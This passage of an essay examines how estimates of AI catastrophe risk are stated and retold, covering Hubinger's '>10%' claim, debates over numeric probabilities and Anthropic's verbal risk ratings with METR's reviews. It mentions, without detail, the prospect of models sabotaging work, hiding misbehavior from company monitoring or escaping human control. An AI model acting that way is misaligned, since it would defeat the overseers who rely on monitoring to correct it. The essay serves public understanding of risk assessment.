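Cantrill mainly disagrees with the estimate itself. He argues that AI acts in the physical world only through systems that people build and control, and that robots are not on course to change this in time. If he is right, "AI could kill all humans" is as misleading as "more than 10%", so his argument is more about whether to warn people than about how to word the warning.

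His essay also changes the claim slightly in retelling it, because he writes that Coxon claimed the ">10%" and Hubinger agreed, when Coxon gave no probability. But the essay explains the time span well, by telling parents of a newborn that it covers the years before their child enters middle school.

### What is the number for?

The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what people hope to achieve by exchanging these estimates. Forecasts can serve as small talk, win attention or build a reputation, but only some help anyone make a decision, and even an accurate forecast may not. Harford retells a story about a mainframe computer maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast didn't cover whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, and the company didn't think seriously about that question.

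Similarly, a government can't tell from an AI catastrophe estimate of "more than 10%" whether to worry most about engineered viruses, weapons or loss of control over AI systems, and each calls for different precautions.

Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, made experts accountable by having them define an event, set a deadline and wait to see whether it happened. Nobody could score forecasts of extinction this way. Harford describes a new project involving Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, that partly avoids this problem. AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI, ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. People can check the forecasts of smaller disasters, and the results may reveal something about the larger ones.

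Those AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Extinction would include a billion deaths, and Hubinger's deadline of 2036 comes before 2050, so to be consistent the forecasters must put the chance of his event below 5%, less than half of his minimum. This disagreement is visible only because both sides gave numbers for comparable outcomes. If both had said that AI "could" cause mass death, they would have seemed to agree.

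### The case for stating a degree of belief

More than two years before the dispute, the blogger Scott Alexander defended such numbers in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Frequentist probabilities come from counting, and Alexander argues that probabilities are also useful for events that happen once or never.

His first argument is that words are less precise than numbers. Suppose a team of experts reports that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. People are also very unlikely to reach Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, but the probabilities are very different. The team could invent more phrases and explain each one, or it could say "5%". A space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, but "unlikely" describes both.

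Alexander also responds to the complaint that people who give a number are claiming to know too much. A coin known to be fair has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that you suspect is biased, if you have no idea which way. The probability describes the balance between the outcomes and doesn't measure how much the speaker knows. He writes that anyone who wants to know that can ask.

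The logic is sound, but the advice to ask doesn't fit how people behave. In the British conversations that Graeber and colleagues studied, people hardly ever asked how reliable something was, and a newspaper reader can't question the person quoted. Speakers who want the public to know that a figure is a personal judgment have to say so themselves.

Alexander also points to skilled forecasters whose percentages match how often events occur. Rounding their forecasts, for example from 17% to 20%, makes them slightly less accurate. A probability can therefore be meaningful without a formal model. But a good record on other events is only weak evidence that someone can forecast extinction, and Alexander agrees that people should be less confident in probabilities about AI.

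He thinks they should state them anyway. He argues that someone with no knowledge at all should put the chance that AI destroys the world at 50%, and that people who find that absurd must know something relevant, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. The 50% is debatable, because it depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone with no knowledge who divided them into extinction, permanent disempowerment and a good outcome could just as well give each a third. His main point, which doesn't depend on the 50%, is that people who have weighed the arguments arrive at some degree of belief, and forbidding them to give a number leaves them with phrases like "a little likely, but not super likely".

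Shendruk and Alexander partly agree about what a famous researcher's probability estimate represents. Shendruk complains that it rests on reputation. Alexander treats it as a pointer to the arguments that convinced the researcher, much like the statement that climatologists believe in global warming. They disagree about whether enough evidence supports those arguments to make the researcher's opinion informative.

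### What insiders mean by "20%"

Dean Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, accepts parts of both positions. He was writing on LessWrong, a forum whose members often state beliefs as percentages. He explains that among them, "a 20% chance that AI kills everyone" means something like "it seems unlikely but far from impossible". Most other people see probabilities in weather forecasts, opinion polls and surgery odds, so they assume the speaker got the number from a well-understood procedure.

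He gives the example of a financial adviser who tells a client that their portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust, and later admits that the number was a guess. The client would be angry even if the adviser had believed the number.

Valentine offers four alternatives and admits that none is very good.

| Alternative | Example | Drawback, according to Valentine |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the whole situation | No good models exist and researchers disagree, but "if I were forced to give a number" it would be 20% | Usually doesn't survive quotation out of context |
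| Use words | "There is a small but serious chance" | Loses the actual estimate |
| Quote a survey | The median researcher's answer, with its margin of error | Isn't the speaker's own answer |
| Decline to give a number | The risk is "way, way too high" and should be the top policy priority | Conveys hardly anything |

Earlier evidence makes two of these look worse than Valentine suggests. "A small but serious chance" reuses "serious", the adjective that caused so much trouble in NIE-29, the 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia. Quoting a survey would not protect the meaning either, because retellings of the AI Impacts surveys changed the outcome, the cause and the group of people the number came from.

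His first alternative keeps the most information, but a reporter can easily quote only its last few words. A shorter qualification in the same clause as the number would be harder to cut. Hubinger used one, "I personally think", and although headlines reduced it to "researcher says", they at least showed that the estimate was one person's.

Valentine's translation of "20%" also poses a problem for Alexander. If insiders use it to mean only "unlikely but far from impossible", they would probably accept 10% or 25% for the same belief. The number is then more exact than the belief it expresses, even among people who understand what kind of number it is.

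### Timothy Gowers starts with the arguments

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) shows the kind of reasoning that can lie behind an estimate. He had agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety, partly because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He describes the debate as a series of layers, starting with the objections that come to mind immediately, then the standard replies, then the answers to those replies.

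In January 2025, Gowers argued against the risk in a recorded conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction. Gowers's main argument was that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now regards this as an initial objection, the kind to which there are replies. He still calls himself far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position, but he asks people who dismiss the risk to find out what those replies are.

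Such an account shows which objections a speaker has considered, which "10%" alone doesn't. Two people may both give that number, one after five minutes' thought and the other after working through several rounds of objections. Knowing this helps a reader judge the number, much as a forecaster's record would if there were one.

Gowers also uses probabilities to think about what to do. If mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, he calculates, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million:

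0.001 × 8.2 billion people = 8.2 million

The calculation requires only the size of the reduction in risk. Someone who puts the total risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 30% could accept the same estimate of that reduction and agree to fund the research without agreeing on p(doom). But nobody knows how much such research would reduce the risk, and this is as hard to estimate as the risk itself.

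A number can also make someone feel obliged to act. Gowers had avoided the subject because he feared what he might conclude. He wondered whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years and didn't make a big effort to reduce that risk.

### What does Anthropic mean by "low"?

Anthropic's official risk reports rate risk in words, which avoids the problems Gold describes. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that would substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, explained "very low" in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) as meaning that the models "do not pose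 a significant risk". A reader can't tell from either phrase whether the risk is 1% or one in a million.

Anthropic later rated the risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In another report, it kept "very low" but added that the risk was higher than before, since the rating alone would have hidden the increase. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, then raised the rating for misalignment to "low".

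The headings that set out this report's argument on misalignment use "low", "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely" rather than percentages. If Anthropic does not tie these words to numbers, readers can't tell whether the change from "very low" to "low" means the risk rose by half or a hundredfold. They also can't tell later whether the rating was wrong, since a catastrophe may or may not happen whether the risk is low or high.

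A list like the climate panel's would solve only part of this, because some of the ratings aren't probabilities. Anthropic rates the "expected harm" from known misalignment as low, and expected harm combines the chance of a disaster with its size. A 1% chance of a million deaths and a 0.01% chance of a hundred million both give an expected 10,000 deaths, but governments might prepare for them very differently.

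Anthropic also has to combine its words. It calls severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior broadly and that nobody has noticed "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this, two of which make it "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose, purely for illustration, that these mean 20% and 40%, and that each line of evidence would move someone there from even odds. If the four are separate, they multiply the odds together:

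0.25 × 0.25 × 0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 0.028, or a chance of about 3%

If all four depended on the same evidence, the answer would stay near 20%. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the report, suggests that they overlap somewhat. It explains that many of Anthropic's claims depend on one assumption, that models are unlikely to be able to hide misbehavior from the company's monitoring. With numbers, a reader could see how much Anthropic had allowed for the overlap.

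### Two organizations agree on "low"

METR also reviewed the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

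Anthropic and METR therefore chose the same word for partly different reasons. A low risk will rise as models improve if it is low because a model can't do much harm, but it may not if it is low because training works well. The same word could also mean 0.1% to one organization and 3% to the other, just as Kent's colleagues all approved "serious possibility" with very different odds in mind.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but called it "plausible" that the models had already crossed a threshold meant as an early warning. "Plausible" could mean a 20% chance or a 70% chance, and a regulator might respond differently to each.

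Official wording also changes when others retell it. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported the change from "very low" to "low" but described the danger as "smaller hazards", although Anthropic was concerned about tampering that could lead to much greater harm later. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) mentions increased concerns but leaves out that the new rating was "low". Someone who read only that summary could easily think Anthropic had called the risk high.

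Anthropic has a reasonable defense for writing "low" instead of a number. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that outsiders could verify or falsify. A precise percentage would hide the lack of settled methods, but "low" doesn't give outsiders a claim they can check. A broad range, such as "between 0.1% and 2% over the next year, in our judgment", would imply less knowledge than a single figure and still give METR something definite to dispute.

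"Low" and "more than 10%" may also both be right. Anthropic rated particular models that existed in July 2026, while Hubinger estimated what AI in general might do over ten years. He was an internal reviewer of the 2025 report that called the risk "very low". Readers who aren't told which systems and time spans the two estimates cover might reasonably suspect that somebody is lying.

### One estimate, rewritten

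Even a clear number is of little use if readers don't know which outcome it refers to. Sebastian Benthall (2026) asks in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* which outcomes could be "similarly bad" to extinction, a phrase that Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks had used. *Varieties of doom* similarly argues that people appear to agree more than they do because "doom" has several meanings.

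Hubinger's post avoids that problem, because he named the death of all humans. As Newport quotes it, his estimate reads "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." A reporter could rewrite this as follows:

> Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the chance of AI killing all humans by September 2036 at more than 10%. He gave no calculation, and nobody has a proven method for making one.

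This wording is based on earlier experiments, which were mostly about other subjects. Nobody has tested whether readers understand or repeat it better than the original.

The first sentence gives readers what they need to avoid the most common mistakes in the September headlines. It uses "killing" instead of "could kill", so it expresses the uncertainty only once. Its date is harder to misreport as 2030 than "the next decade" was. "More than" shows that the figure is a minimum. The sentence also has no "unlikely" or "serious" that someone could repeat in place of the number.

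The words "personally judges" are meant to keep readers from assuming the figure was calculated if an editor cuts the second sentence. "Guesses" would be plainer, but Hubinger might fairly object that he has spent years on the subject. A headline could be shortened to "Anthropic researcher's personal estimate: over 10% chance AI kills everyone by 2036". That is 12 words, three fewer than Fox Business's headline.

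Only Hubinger, not a reporter, could replace the minimum with a range and a best estimate, and explain which arguments led him to it.
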